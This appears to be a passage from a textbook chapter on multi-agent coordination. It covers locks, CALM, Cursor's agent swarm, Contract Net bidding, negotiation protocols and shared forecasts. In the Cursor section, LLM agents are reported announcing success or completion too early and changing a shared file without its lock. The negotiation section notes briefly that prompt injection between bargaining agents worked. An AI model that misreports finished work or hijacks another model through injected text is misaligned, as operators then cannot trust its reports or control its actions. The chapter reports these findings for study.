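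Software designers often choose the fixed order in the last row because it needs no dispatcher. But an agent must then know what it will need before it starts, or it may find that it needs an earlier item in the order while already holding a later one.

### How one lock limits a fleet

Locks can prevent errors and still waste most of the agents. Suppose each task takes w minutes of independent work and h minutes during which the agent must hold one particular lock. An agent working alone finishes a task every w + h minutes. However many agents there are, only one can hold the lock at a time, so together they can finish at most one task every h minutes. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the limit:

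speed-up ≤ (w + h) / h

With w = 10 and h = 5, the limit is 15 / 5 = 3, so twenty agents do the work of three. If the agents hold the lock for only half a minute, the limit rises to 10.5 / 0.5 = 21, and the lock need not slow a team of twenty. Real teams do somewhat worse than the limit because agents reach the lock at uneven intervals, which sometimes leaves it idle.

The same formula applies to the charging docks. A robot works for 150 minutes and occupies a dock for 30, so one dock can serve 180 / 30 = 6 robots, and each extra dock can serve six more. Splitting one lock into several helps in the same way, as long as agents spread evenly among them.

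Fennell and Lesser (1975), in *Parallelism in AI Problem Solving*, measured the effect in Hearsay-II, the speech system with the original blackboard. They simulated running some of its knowledge sources on several processors at once. Four processors did the work of 3.80 fully used ones, eight the work of 4.32, and sixteen the work of 4.16.

At most 6% of attempts to take a lock led to a wait, but with sixteen processors, a blocked knowledge source waited about two seconds, nearly as long as an average knowledge source took to run. Many knowledge sources started by locking a whole region of the blackboard, covering everything they might read or change, and held the lock until they finished. At one point in the simulation, a single knowledge source's locks were blocking six other processes.

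When Fennell and Lesser removed the locks, supplied all the sound at once and provided more processors than the system could use, the system did the work of 11.84 processors. The change to the input probably explains little of this gain. In a test with one more knowledge source and the locks in place, supplying the sound all at once only raised the figure from 5.28 to 5.60. Running without locks would have left the data unprotected, so 11.84 is an upper limit. Apart from the waiting, locks and other bookkeeping for parallel work took about half the running time, so the system needed a twofold speed-up to break even.

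Hearsay-II also let a process tag an entry it relied on instead of locking it. If another process changed the entry, the system sent a warning, and the first process checked for warnings before it wrote anything. Tags caused the least waiting but required the most computation, and programmers found them hard to add to knowledge sources that searched by trial and error. Most knowledge sources in the simulation therefore used locks.

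### Agents that think for minutes

LLM agents make the gap between reading and writing much longer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a model may reason for seconds or minutes, while the tool it uses finishes in milliseconds. In one of their examples, an agent reads a file of helper functions and starts writing code that calls one of them, while a second agent renames that function. Both do their jobs correctly, but the program breaks. An agent can also act on an outdated message, for example by starting on a plan before another agent's correction arrives.

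Yang and colleagues argue that many failures researchers attribute to poor communication are really problems of this kind. They make this argument in a position paper, and some of the failures they count, such as agents submitting an answer too early, could have other causes.

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the methods directly in *CoAgent*. They paired each of five office tasks and five cloud-computing tasks with a second task designed to conflict with it. Two agents using DeepSeek V4 Flash carried out each pair ten times under each method. A run counted as correct if its result matched what the agents would have produced working one after the other, in either order.

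In one pair, agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of its software. Agent B had to create a canary, a trial copy of one service that would later take a small share of real traffic. Agent A listed the services before the canary existed, and agent B read the service's software version before A repaired it. Both agents reported success, but the canary had the faulty version.

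| Method | Time | Final state | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Correct | |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Faulty canary | Each agent acted on an outdated reading |
| Locks | 53.1 s | Correct | The agents deadlocked, and B had to start again |
| Version checks | 63.7 s | Correct | B failed its check and lost about 32 s of work |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Correct | B received a warning and changed one setting |

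Across all ten pairs, uncoordinated agents were correct in only 13% of trials. Locks led to 0.81 deadlocks per trial and saved almost no time, at 1.04 times the speed of working in turn. Agents tend to read widely when they start, so each soon held read locks on items the other wanted to change. Version checks were slower than working in turn, at 0.93 times the speed, and used 1.83 times as many tokens because agents kept repeating discarded work. Lyu and colleagues built every pair to conflict, so these figures describe heavy contention and would overstate the problems where agents rarely conflict.

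CoAgent, the team's own system, revives the idea behind Hearsay-II's tags. It sets a notional order for the agents at the start but lets them all work at once. When an agent changes something that a later agent in the order has read, the system notifies the later agent, which decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected work. Each tool prepares a way to undo its action before carrying it out, so the system can reverse writes that happened in the wrong order. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as having the agents work in turn and used 1.15 times as many tokens. In five of the 100 trials, an agent misjudged whether a change it was notified about mattered. A lock would have prevented these errors.

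Dividing ownership prevents lost updates, but an owner may still act on outdated information about another agent's work. In the canary case, agent A changed only existing services and agent B only created a new one, so they never wrote to the same item. They still interfered because each relied on something the other was changing.

Version checks can also miss such reads, because they depend on the software knowing what each agent has read. *S-Bus* (2026) reconstructs this from the requests agents send over the network and limits its guarantees to the reads it can observe. Lyu and colleagues note that 74% of reads in one of its coding tests were invisible to it. An agent that relies on its memory of a file it read an hour ago sends no new request.

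### Results that only accumulate

Some work needs none of this machinery. Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, explain a theorem that marks the boundary. Let P(S) be the set of conclusions that a program draws from a set of facts S. The program is monotonic if adding facts never removes a conclusion:

if S ⊆ T, then P(S) ⊆ P(T)

The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") holds that a program can run on several machines without coordination and still give a consistent result if and only if it is monotonic. A result is consistent here if it does not depend on the order in which messages arrive.

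Listing the robots that have ever reported a worn battery is monotonic. Reports can reach different copies of the board in any order, and combining the copies still gives the same list. The statement "Dock 3 has no booking for 9:00" is not monotonic, because it depends on the absence of a booking. An agent may be reading a copy that a booking hasn't reached yet, so it can't rely on the statement without checking that no booking is still on its way.

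Hellerstein and Alvaro illustrate the boundary with two similar-looking tasks. To detect a deadlock, machines pool what they know about which process is waiting for which. Once a machine finds a circle of processes each waiting for the next, it can report the deadlock at once, because no further information can make the circle disappear. Before clearing unused data from memory, a machine must hear from every other machine to establish that nothing still refers to that data.

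Designers can sometimes restructure work so that it needs less coordination. In a shopping cart that Amazon described, several servers record the same customer's changes. Deleting an item is a retraction, but the servers can keep one growing list of additions and another of deletions, and merge both in any order. A change that arrives after checkout would still be lost. In a later design, the customer's browser sends a list of all earlier changes with the checkout request, and each server waits until it has processed everything on the list. A hospital planner could similarly wait for battery reports from twenty named robots, without having to guess whether more were coming.

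Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, applies the theorem to LLM agents. In one example, a travel-planning system whose agents share a notebook and an orchestrator solved 25% of its tasks, compared with 7.5% for a single agent. Meiklejohn argues that the notebook needed no locks because agents only added to it.

This is right about the notebook as a data store, but not about the agents that read it. The theorem assumes that conclusions depend only on the facts, whereas an LLM agent may write something different if it reads the notebook a minute earlier. All copies of the notebook will eventually agree, but two runs of the same task may still produce different plans. DeLM, the coding system that records corrections as new log entries, has a related limitation. Its log only grows, but to know whether an entry is still valid, an agent has to check that no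 correction has been added.

Software can take the idea further with data types that merge simultaneous edits into the same result regardless of the order in which they are applied. *CodeCRDT* (2025) uses them to coordinate LLM agents that write code together. These types ensure that every agent ends up with the same text, but that text may still be a broken program. They also work only for operations whose order doesn't matter, and Lyu and colleagues say this excludes most business logic.

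*Complete CALM* (2026) notes that, for programs that do retract conclusions, earlier CALM results show only that coordination is needed somewhere, not where. In *CoAct*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, agents freely use tools that change nothing and write short messages about what they find to a shared memory. Before any agent takes an action that changes the shared surroundings, the group chooses it together. In a hospital, robots could examine the board and compare routes independently, then agree before any of them booked a dock or called a lift.

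In tests on mathematics, web research, financial analysis and assisting users, CoAct did better than a single agent, parallel agents that did not communicate, and a group with free-form discussion. Adding agents or using a stronger model did not always improve the results. The joint choice also works like a lock shared by the whole group, so the method suits tasks that need much investigation and few actions.

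### How Cursor moved from locks to ownership

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, tried most of these methods while using agents to build a web browser. Lin, who led the work, began with one agent running Claude Opus 4.5, which lost track of the project and kept announcing success too early. The team switched to GPT-5.1 and then GPT-5.2, which followed instructions more precisely, and started running many agents at once.

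In the first group, described earlier, equal agents shared a locked file. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) that twenty such agents produced about as much as two or three. The formula above predicts this output if agents held the lock for between a third and a half of each task. Some agents also crashed while holding the lock, tried to take it when they already had it, or changed the file without it. Leases would have freed the locks of crashed agents, and a store that enforced the rules would have refused the unlocked changes, but neither would have helped with agents that held the lock for too long.

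The team then replaced locks with version checks, which were simpler and reduced the overhead. Version checks can protect an agent's claim to a task, but they don't give it a reason to choose a hard one. The agents still avoided difficult tasks and picked small, safe changes. Lin attributes this to the lack of hierarchy, which left no agent responsible for a large part of the project.

The next design gave agents separate roles. A planner wrote the plan, an executor assigned tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether the work was complete. This solved many of the problems, but the slowest worker held up each round, and a plan fixed in advance could not adapt to what workers discovered. Merging the planner into the executor made the system more flexible but overloaded the executor, which sometimes stopped assigning work, did tasks itself or declared the project finished too soon.

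In the final design, Lin divided ownership of the project among planners. A root planner is responsible for the whole project and can hand parts of it to subplanners, which can divide their parts further. Planners write no code. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code, and sends back a report with its changes and any concerns. Workers don't communicate with one another.

When agents work on separate copies, conflicts are postponed until their changes are merged. Cursor first added an integrator, an agent that checked and merged everyone's work. Hundreds of workers had to go through this one agent, and it soon became a bottleneck, as the formula predicts for any step that all tasks must pass through one at a time. The team removed the integrator and let workers merge their own changes.

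Requiring perfect code before every change caused a similar bottleneck. One small error could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it and overwrote one another's repairs. Cursor accepted a low, steady rate of errors and suggested a final clean-up before release. The system ran for a week and made about 1,000 changes an hour at its peak. Cursor later described the browser as a proof of concept that fell far short of polished software.

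With newer models, the errors did not always stay steady. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026) compared the old system with a redesigned one on a new task, writing a version of the SQLite database from its 835-page manual. Each comparison used the same models and the same time limit. With Grok 4.5, the old system produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, at an accelerating rate, and the team paused it before the end of the second hour. The new system produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. In the old run, 1,173 agents had worked on the most contested file, which had 7,771 conflicts, compared with 47 for the most contested file in the new run.

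The team ran four combinations of models. Two used a single model throughout, either GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.5. The other two used Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5 as planner, with Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker. After four hours, the new system passed 73% to 85% of a hidden set of tests, and the old one passed 11% to 77%. All four combinations eventually passed every test under the new system.

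Several of the changes made ownership more precise. Planners now have to make sure that each question is decided in only one part of the project, and they record decisions in shared documents that the code refers to. When a file grows too large, the system blocks other changes to it while an agent splits it into smaller files, so that fewer agents compete for the same one. A neutral agent settles merge conflicts, because workers tended to overwrite the other change or abandon their own. This brings back part of the integrator's job, but only for changes that conflict, so most work doesn't have to wait for the neutral agent.

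Cursor also replaced the version-control software and added several kinds of review, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of ownership. How well the design works also depends on the model. The team had planned to use the newer GPT-5.6 Sol instead of GPT-5.5, but Sol was more sensitive to the wording of instructions and fell into runaway loops, which none of the other models did.

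## Assigning work and settling rival claims: bidding and negotiation

Cursor's planners could give any task to any worker because the workers were largely interchangeable. Delivery robots often differ in ways that matter for a job. One may have a refrigerated compartment, another may already be on the right floor, and a third may have a nearly empty battery. A dispatcher without this information can ask each robot for a bid, an estimate of what the job would require, such as time or battery charge, and use the bids to assign the job. If the robots belong to different owners, the dispatcher may have no authority over them, and the owners' agents must negotiate. Both bidding and negotiation can follow a protocol, a fixed set of permitted messages and moves with rules for what follows each.

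### The Contract Net, message by message

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes the best-known bidding protocol for agents. The agent offering a job is its manager, and the agent that takes the job is its contractor. These roles apply only to that job, so a contractor can split its job into parts and become the manager of those parts.

1. The manager announces the job. The announcement briefly describes the job and states who may bid (robots with a refrigerated compartment), what a bid must contain (position and battery level) and the deadline.
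2. Each idle robot that qualifies compares the announcement with others it has received and can bid on the job it prefers.
3. The manager ranks the bids and sends an award, with the details the winner needs to start. It can do this as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives, without waiting for the deadline.
4. The contractor reports the result, or sends interim reports during a long job. If it fails, the manager can announce the job again.

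If six of the twenty robots bid, the exchange takes nine messages when the manager can reach all of them with one broadcast, and 28 when it has to contact each robot separately.

In bidding, managers and bidders both choose, whereas on a blackboard helpers volunteer for posted requests. Smith simulated a network of sensors that tracked vehicles. To work for the nearest manager, each sensor waited until just before the deadline of the nearest one it had heard from, then bid. Each manager needed sensors of different types spread across its area, so it picked a suitable set from the bids, and neither side had to know how the other chose.

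A manager that receives no bids can't tell whether every robot is busy, is unqualified or has ranked another job higher. Smith therefore let managers demand an immediate reply giving the reason. When most robots are busy, an idle robot can instead announce that it is free, and a manager can award it a waiting job.

Bids are binding, so a robot with several bids outstanding may win several jobs and have to queue them. Letting robots refuse awards would prevent this, but would require at least one more message per award.

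### A cheap first award and an expensive second

Awarding each job to the lowest bidder can produce a poor overall assignment. Suppose two robots can each take one job, at these costs:

| | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Robot 2 | 2 | 10 |

The manager announces A first. Robot 1 bids 1, robot 2 bids 2, and robot 1 wins. When the manager announces B, only robot 2 is free, and it bids 10, bringing the total to 11. If robot 1 had taken B and robot 2 had taken A, the total would have been 4. The manager accepted the lowest available bid each time, but giving A to robot 1 left it unavailable for B, and only robot 1 could have made a low bid for B.

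The manager can avoid this by announcing both jobs together and asking each robot to bid on both. It then compares the two possible assignments, whose bids total 11 and 4. This takes five messages before work starts, compared with seven for separate announcements, although each robot's reply is longer. With twenty robots and twenty jobs, the manager would receive 400 bids, and the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such problems, would find the assignment with the lowest total almost instantly. But the manager must wait until it knows about both jobs, and a hospital can't delay an urgent blood sample in case a linen delivery comes up.

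If a robot can take several jobs, it may also need to bid on bundles, because doing one job can make another easier. Suppose robot 1 could do both A and B in one trip and bid 2.5 for the pair. The manager could then give it both jobs and reduce the total from 4 to 2.5. But ten jobs can form 1,023 bundles, and twenty can form more than a million. Finding the best combination of bids is also hard. *COALESCE* (2025) notes that assigning tasks to agents is often NP-hard, meaning no known method quickly finds the best answer in every large case. Designers usually limit the permitted bundles or accept a good assignment that may not be the best.

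The robots can also correct a poor assignment afterwards. In the example, robot 2 can propose swapping jobs. The swap raises robot 1's cost by 1 and lowers robot 2's by 8, so the total drops from 11 to 4. If the robots have different owners, robot 2's owner can pay robot 1's between 1 and 8, and both will gain. The proposal and acceptance bring the count to nine messages. The protocol must allow swaps because robot 1 already had a job, so robot 2 couldn't just pass B to it.

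Even swapping jobs in pairs sometimes fails to find the best assignment. Suppose three robots each have a job that takes them 2 units of effort. Robot 1 could do robot 2's job with 1 unit, robot 2 could do robot 3's with 1, and robot 3 could do robot 1's with 1, but the remaining job would take each robot 10. Any swap between two robots raises their combined effort from 4 to 11, so they will reject it. If all three jobs move at once, the total falls from 6 to 3. A fleet of twenty contains 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so checking every possible exchange soon takes a lot of computation. The robots must also finish trading before they start work.

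### Bidders that misjudge themselves

The examples assume that bids are accurate, but bidders may lie, and even honest ones can be wrong. A later section covers payments that remove the motive to lie. A robot can estimate how demanding a trip will be from the distance and its battery level, but an LLM agent often doesn't know whether it can do a task until it tries. In the version of the Contract Net in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, bids include the agent's confidence, so a poor estimate can send the job to the wrong bidder.

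Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) analyse what accurate bids would be worth in *MarketBench*. Suppose a completed task is worth $10. A cheap agent costs $1 per attempt and can do half of all tasks, an expensive one costs $4 and can do 80%, and their successes are independent. Using only the cheap agent, only the expensive one, or both on every task earns an average profit of $4 per task. If each agent knew in advance which tasks it could do, the cheap one would take half of them, the expensive one would take another 40%, and neither would attempt the rest. The average profit would then be 0.5 × 9 + 0.4 × 6 = $6.90 per task.

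Fradkin and Krishnan then asked six models from 2025 to predict their chance of success, p, and their token use on 93 software repairs. From each prediction they calculated the lowest payment at which the model would expect to break even, given a $2 penalty for failure:

bid = (token cost + 2 × (1 − p)) / p

In a simulated auction, the model won the task if its bid was below a limit drawn at random between $0 and $1.

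Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks. Gemini had predicted an average success rate of 92.9% and won 84.6% of its auctions, while GPT-5.2 had predicted 63.2% and won 5.4%. Excluding token costs, Gemini's average prediction gives a bid of $0.15 and GPT-5.2's gives $1.16, which is above every possible limit. Their actual success rate would have given a bid of $0.48. Both models also underestimated their token use, Gemini by a factor of about 30.

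Showing the models their record on other tasks improved their predictions but left their average profit at about 8 cents per task, 23 cents below what they would have earned with perfect knowledge. Each auction had only one bidder, so the experiment measured distortion in bids, not competition between agents. Since a manager could keep its own record of each agent's success rate, bidding is useful mainly when agents know something about the particular task that the record doesn't show.

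Agents could also learn how to bid from earlier auction results. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) compares four learning methods. It notes that identical agents competing for profit would expect to earn nothing, so they would have no reason to risk bidding. Its agents therefore differ in their costs, prompts and rules of thumb. Twenty robots with one owner don't have this problem, because they can report their costs without needing to make a profit.

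### Negotiation by monotonic concession

Bidding works when one party has the authority to award the work. If two contractors have equal claims to the charging docks, neither can award the slots to itself. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) argue in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* that the rules of interaction matter especially when the machines have different designers.

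The monotonic concession protocol limits haggling between two agents to a few moves. Both agents make an offer at the same time. If either finds the other's offer at least as good as its own, they have a deal. Otherwise, in the next round, each must either repeat its offer or make one that is better for the other agent. If both repeat their offers, the negotiation ends without a deal.

The protocol doesn't tell an agent when to concede. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) distinguish the protocol, which sets the rules for everyone, from the strategy that an agent uses within them. A common strategy for this protocol is Zeuthen's rule, which compares how willing each side is to risk having no deal:

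risk = (value to me of my offer − value to me of your offer) / value to me of my offer

The numerator is what an agent loses by accepting the other's offer, and the denominator is what it loses if there is no deal. An agent with a low ratio has relatively little to lose by giving way, so it concedes just enough to make the other agent's risk lower than its own. Endriss (2006), in *Bilateral Negotiation*, credits Rosenschein and Zlotkin with naming both the protocol and the strategy in 1994, though the ideas are older.

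Suppose contractors Red and Blue are choosing between five dock timetables. The values are extra deliveries per shift compared with having no agreement.

| Timetable | Value to Red | Value to Blue | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 36 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 42 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | 35 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 16 |

Each agent first proposes its favourite option. Red's risk is (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.80 and Blue's is (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75, so Blue concedes first.

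| Round | Red offers | Blue offers | Red's risk | Blue's risk | Next to concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Blue |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 | Red |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.43 | Blue |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.33 | Red |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | | | Deal |

They settle on timetable 3, which has the highest product. Rearranging the two risk formulas shows that Red's risk is lower than Blue's exactly when Red's current offer has the lower product. The side whose offer has the lower product therefore always concedes, so a side proposing the timetable with the highest product never has to concede to an offer with a lower one.

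### What the protocol guarantees and assumes

The protocol always ends, because the list of timetables is finite and every round brings either a concession or the end of the negotiation. If the list contains only timetables that both agents prefer to no agreement, neither can end up worse off than with no agreement. The protocol alone does not guarantee a deal, since both agents can refuse to concede. If both follow Zeuthen's rule and have a way to settle ties, they will reach a deal, and no other timetable on the list would be better for both.

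These guarantees depend on three assumptions. First, each side must know what the offers are worth to the other. Zeuthen's rule requires the actual values, which competing contractors may hide or misstate. The protocol only requires each side to know whether a new offer is better for the other, which is easy when they are negotiating a price but harder when they are negotiating timetables with many slots.

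Private values also limit what any other protocol can achieve. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1983 theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite about a buyer and a seller who each keep their price limit private. In general, no trading rule can secure every worthwhile trade while also making honesty each side's best strategy, letting either side walk away and needing no outside money.

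Second, the agents need a shared language for offers. Smith's protocol had a common language for every message field. Two contractors who agree on "the 9:00 slot" still have a problem if one means arrival at the dock and the other means the start of charging.

The third assumption is that agents keep their commitments. A firm that breaks a contract can lose money or future business, but *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that LLM agents usually exist for only one task, so there is nobody left to penalise. The operator or the software has to enforce the agreement. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this for pairs of agents in Minecraft. A proposal states what each agent will do, and the receiver owes its part only after the software confirms that it has received the promised materials. The software checks separately whether the agents kept the agreement and whether the agreement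 achieved the task, since agents can carry out a bad plan exactly as agreed.

### How language models bargain

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over a supply contract. The seller could make each unit for 30, and the buyer could resell it for 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40. The buyer and seller took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and could send messages with their offers. If they failed to agree, neither earned anything. Liang and Xu instructed both sides to reject any deal that would lose them money.

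In the main experiment, each model negotiated with a copy of itself 240 times. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and secured 95.4% of the available profit, but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational bargainers. The three weakest models made deals that lost money for one side in 19.2% of their negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for the middle three and zero for the strongest three. Nearly all the loss-making deals came from the two models without a separate reasoning stage.

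Monotonic concession rules out such deals by restricting what agents can offer. In Liang and Xu's experiment, each model had to work out whether a deal was profitable and then follow an instruction to reject it if it wasn't. A fixed message format does not protect an agent unless something also checks the contents. When agents exchanged only numbers, the results were slightly worse: they reached agreement in 96.4% of negotiations and captured 92.8% of the available profit.

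Bergemann and colleagues show that whether a model avoids bad deals can depend on its opponent. They ran 15,000 price negotiations between five older models, with separate commands for binding offers and ordinary messages. In a third of the negotiations, no deal should have been possible because the seller's lowest acceptable price was above the buyer's highest. When OpenAI's o3 was the buyer in these cases, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5%. o3 never sold at a loss when it negotiated with itself. A model that makes no bad deals with a copy of itself could therefore make them with a more forceful bargainer.

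Software can prevent these losses by checking each acceptance against the agent's price limit before sending it. The limit stays private if the check runs on the agent's own side. Liang and Xu recommend automatic profit checks on both sides when weaker models negotiate.

Even safe agents can be hard to predict. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the buyer got 38% of the profit when GPT-5.2 negotiated with itself and 91% when Qwen3-Max did, under the same instructions. A company that changes its model may therefore change how the profit from its contracts is split, even if the protocol stays the same.

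### Fixed protocols and open conversation

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) compared open conversation with a fixed protocol. Two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. One valued A twice as highly as B, and the other had the opposite preference. Giving each agent all of its preferred good would maximize their joint value, while splitting both goods evenly would yield 75% of that maximum. The researchers ran 30 trials per condition with each of two fairly small models. In one condition, software also checked each message against the protocol's rules before delivering it. The table gives the average share of the maximum value in successful negotiations, with the standard deviation in brackets.

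| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | 75.3% (10.2) | 76.1% (9.3) |
| Fixed protocol | 75.8% (15.2) | 83.5% (6.6) |
| Fixed protocol with checks | 78.2% (8.3) | 82.8% (5.8) |

The fixed protocol made the stronger model's results better and more consistent, but it made the weaker model's results more variable until the researchers added the checks. Agents in the two structured conditions always reached a deal, but they left between 16.5% and 24.2% of the value unclaimed on average, so neither the protocol nor the checks reliably led them to the best trade.

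A third party makes agreement harder, partly because an offer that is better for one opponent may be worse for the other. Albayaydh and Zhao also gave three agents six rounds to agree on how to divide five tasks. The agents reached agreement in only one of 24 trials. The researchers had not saved the transcripts, so they couldn't tell how much the small model and the strict message format each contributed to the failures.

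In open conversation, wording can also change the result. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 people write instructions for GPT-4o-mini agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but gained less per deal. Prompt injection, in which an agent's message contains text meant to take control of the other model, was also effective. Tone makes no difference under Zeuthen's rule because only the offers count, and a message limited to a timetable number leaves no room for an injected instruction.

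Fixed protocols are easier to audit. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a price in free text may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Albayaydh and Zhao's software recorded three failures in 30 open conversations between agents using the smaller model, but two were agreements that it had not recognised. In one, the agents had agreed without using the word "accept". If the software running the hospital's docks made the same mistake, both contractors would believe they had a timetable, but the docks would not be following it.

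A compact protocol can also save time. In GenCoord, small trained agents did as well with short coded proposals as with free-form messages, and the median time to reach a commitment fell by 68%. The saving came from the shorter messages rather than their structure. When Zhu and colleagues put the same information into JSON, a common structured format, with every field name written out, the agents took nearly as long as with free-form messages.

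Open conversation has an advantage when an agent thinks of an offer that the designers did not foresee. Suppose Blue is willing to carry Red's linen at night in exchange for two early charging slots. Both might prefer this to all five timetables, but the protocol has no way to express it. In conversation, Blue can suggest it. However, if the agents can keep adding new ideas, the negotiation is no longer guaranteed to end.

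Some systems combine the two. The binding offers in Bergemann and colleagues' experiment have a field for side offers, and *LLM-X* (2026) lets agents put free text inside fixed types of message, such as a call for proposals, an offer or an acceptance. The contractors' agents could similarly talk freely for a set number of rounds and add to the list any proposal that both prefer to no agreement. Blue's linen offer, for example, would become timetable 6. The agents would then close the list and bargain over it by monotonic concession, so the negotiation would still be certain to end.

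## Giving all agents the same forecast

Agents that all read the same forecast can coordinate with far fewer messages than agents that bargain. Two contractors negotiating dock timetables, for example, need several rounds of messages before either can act. Suppose instead that the hospital broadcasts a forecast to every robot. At 7:30 all four docks are free, so based on current demand, a robot with a half-full battery has no reason to charge yet. If the forecast shows long queues from 8:30, that robot has reason to charge now, and a robot with a fuller battery has reason to wait until the queues clear. The robots need only this one broadcast and don't have to ask each other about their plans.

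A shared forecast works as a loop:

1. The robots report their battery levels and positions, and the docks report whether they are in use.
2. A model predicts how many robots will want each dock over the next few hours.
3. The hospital publishes the prediction on the board, with the time of the latest readings.
4. Each robot decides when and where to charge, using the forecast and its own list of jobs.
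5. The forecasting software compares the prediction with what happened and adjusts the model, and the loop starts again.

Step 4 matters because robots change dock use when they act on a forecast of it. A weather forecaster can use a similar loop without worrying about that step, since carrying an umbrella doesn't change the rain.

### Twelve robots at the north docks

Suppose two of the docks are at the north end of the hospital and two at the south end. Twelve robots need a charge at 9:00. Based on previous days, the north pair is forecast to be free and the south pair busy, so all twelve go north. The last two wait two and a half hours, and the average wait is 75 minutes. The south docks stand empty because the robots that usually go there followed the forecast too. With six robots at each pair, the average wait would have been 30 minutes.

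If the agents learn from that morning, they may only reverse the error. If the next forecast is for a crowd in the north, all twelve go south. Mareček, Shorten and Yu (2014), in *r-Extreme Signalling for Congestion Control*, describe the same cycle on two similar roads into a city. An authority announces travel times of 10 and 20 minutes, drivers crowd onto the faster road, and the congestion then alternates between the two. In *Signalling and obfuscation for congestion control* (2014), they call this flapping and attribute it to delay, because agents choose based on past observations but their choices determine later congestion.

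Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, illustrated the difficulty with a puzzle about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week 100 people decide whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. They can't consult one another and know only the attendance in past weeks. Any expectation they all share will be wrong, because they will all go if they expect a quiet night and all stay home if they expect a crowd.

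Arthur then simulated people whose forecasts differed. Each person received a random selection from a pool of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and acted on whichever had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60. On average, 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and 60% predicted fewer, although the rules in each group kept changing. When too many rules predicted a crowd, attendance fell, which made rules that predicted low attendance more credible.

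This result depends on people using different rules. Arthur notes that everyone would go every week if every rule always predicted fewer than 60 people, and he asks what would happen if everyone had the same set of rules. With the same rules and the same attendance record, they would all rank the rules alike and make the same choice, so attendance would always be 0 or 100. Robots in a fleet would likewise all make the same choice if they read one forecast and responded to it in the same way.

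### Three ways to divide the robots

The simplest fix is to have each robot toss a coin. The number that go north then has a mean of 12 × 0.5 = 6 and a standard deviation of √(12 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.73. The robots split evenly on only 23% of mornings, and on 15% of mornings one pair of docks gets nine or more. Random choice works better for large groups. With 1,200 robots, the standard deviation would be 17.3, which is 1.4% of the fleet instead of 14%. The probabilities should also match the available capacity, so if one south dock is out of order, each robot should go north with a probability of two-thirds.

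Mareček, Shorten and Yu get a similar effect without coin tosses by publishing a range for each option, from the lowest to the highest cost in past periods. Suppose waits at the north docks have ranged from 5 to 40 minutes and waits at the south docks from 15 to 25. A robot that goes by the best case chooses north, and one that goes by the worst case chooses south. They prove that the division of agents settles into a stable pattern if each period brings a new mix of bold and cautious agents and costs don't rise too steeply with crowding. The hospital's robots would all weigh the range the same way unless the designer gave them different weights.

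With reservations, the board accepts only six bookings for each pair of docks, so exactly six robots go to each pair every morning. This requires a request and a reply for every robot, or 24 messages instead of one broadcast. The board also needs protection against lost updates, and the robots must keep to their bookings.

The remaining repair is a forecast that allows for the robots' response to it. Let f be the number of robots that the forecast puts at the north pair, and R(f) the average number that go there after reading it. The forecast comes true, on average, if

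R(f) = f

A value of f that satisfies this is called a fixed point. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed that a fixed point exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the response jump. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains this result. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the response up the side, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point forecast and response are equal.

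Identical robots can violate this condition. Suppose all twelve go north when f is below 6 and none do when f is 6 or more. The response jumps from 12 to 0, so no forecast comes true. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives an equivalent example, in which a forecaster that relearns from each outcome alternates between the two extremes forever. A forecast of 6 has the smallest squared error, but it is still off by six robots because none go north.

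A designer can smooth the robots' response to the forecast by giving them different thresholds, or by letting them choose at random with odds that depend on the forecast. Random choice makes the forecast correct on average, but the number of robots making each choice still varies from morning to morning.

An accurate forecast may still be a poor plan. If the north docks are closer to the wards, robots may tolerate longer queues there, and a forecast of nine robots in the north and three in the south might be accurate every day. The average wait would then be 42.5 minutes, compared with 30 for an even split.

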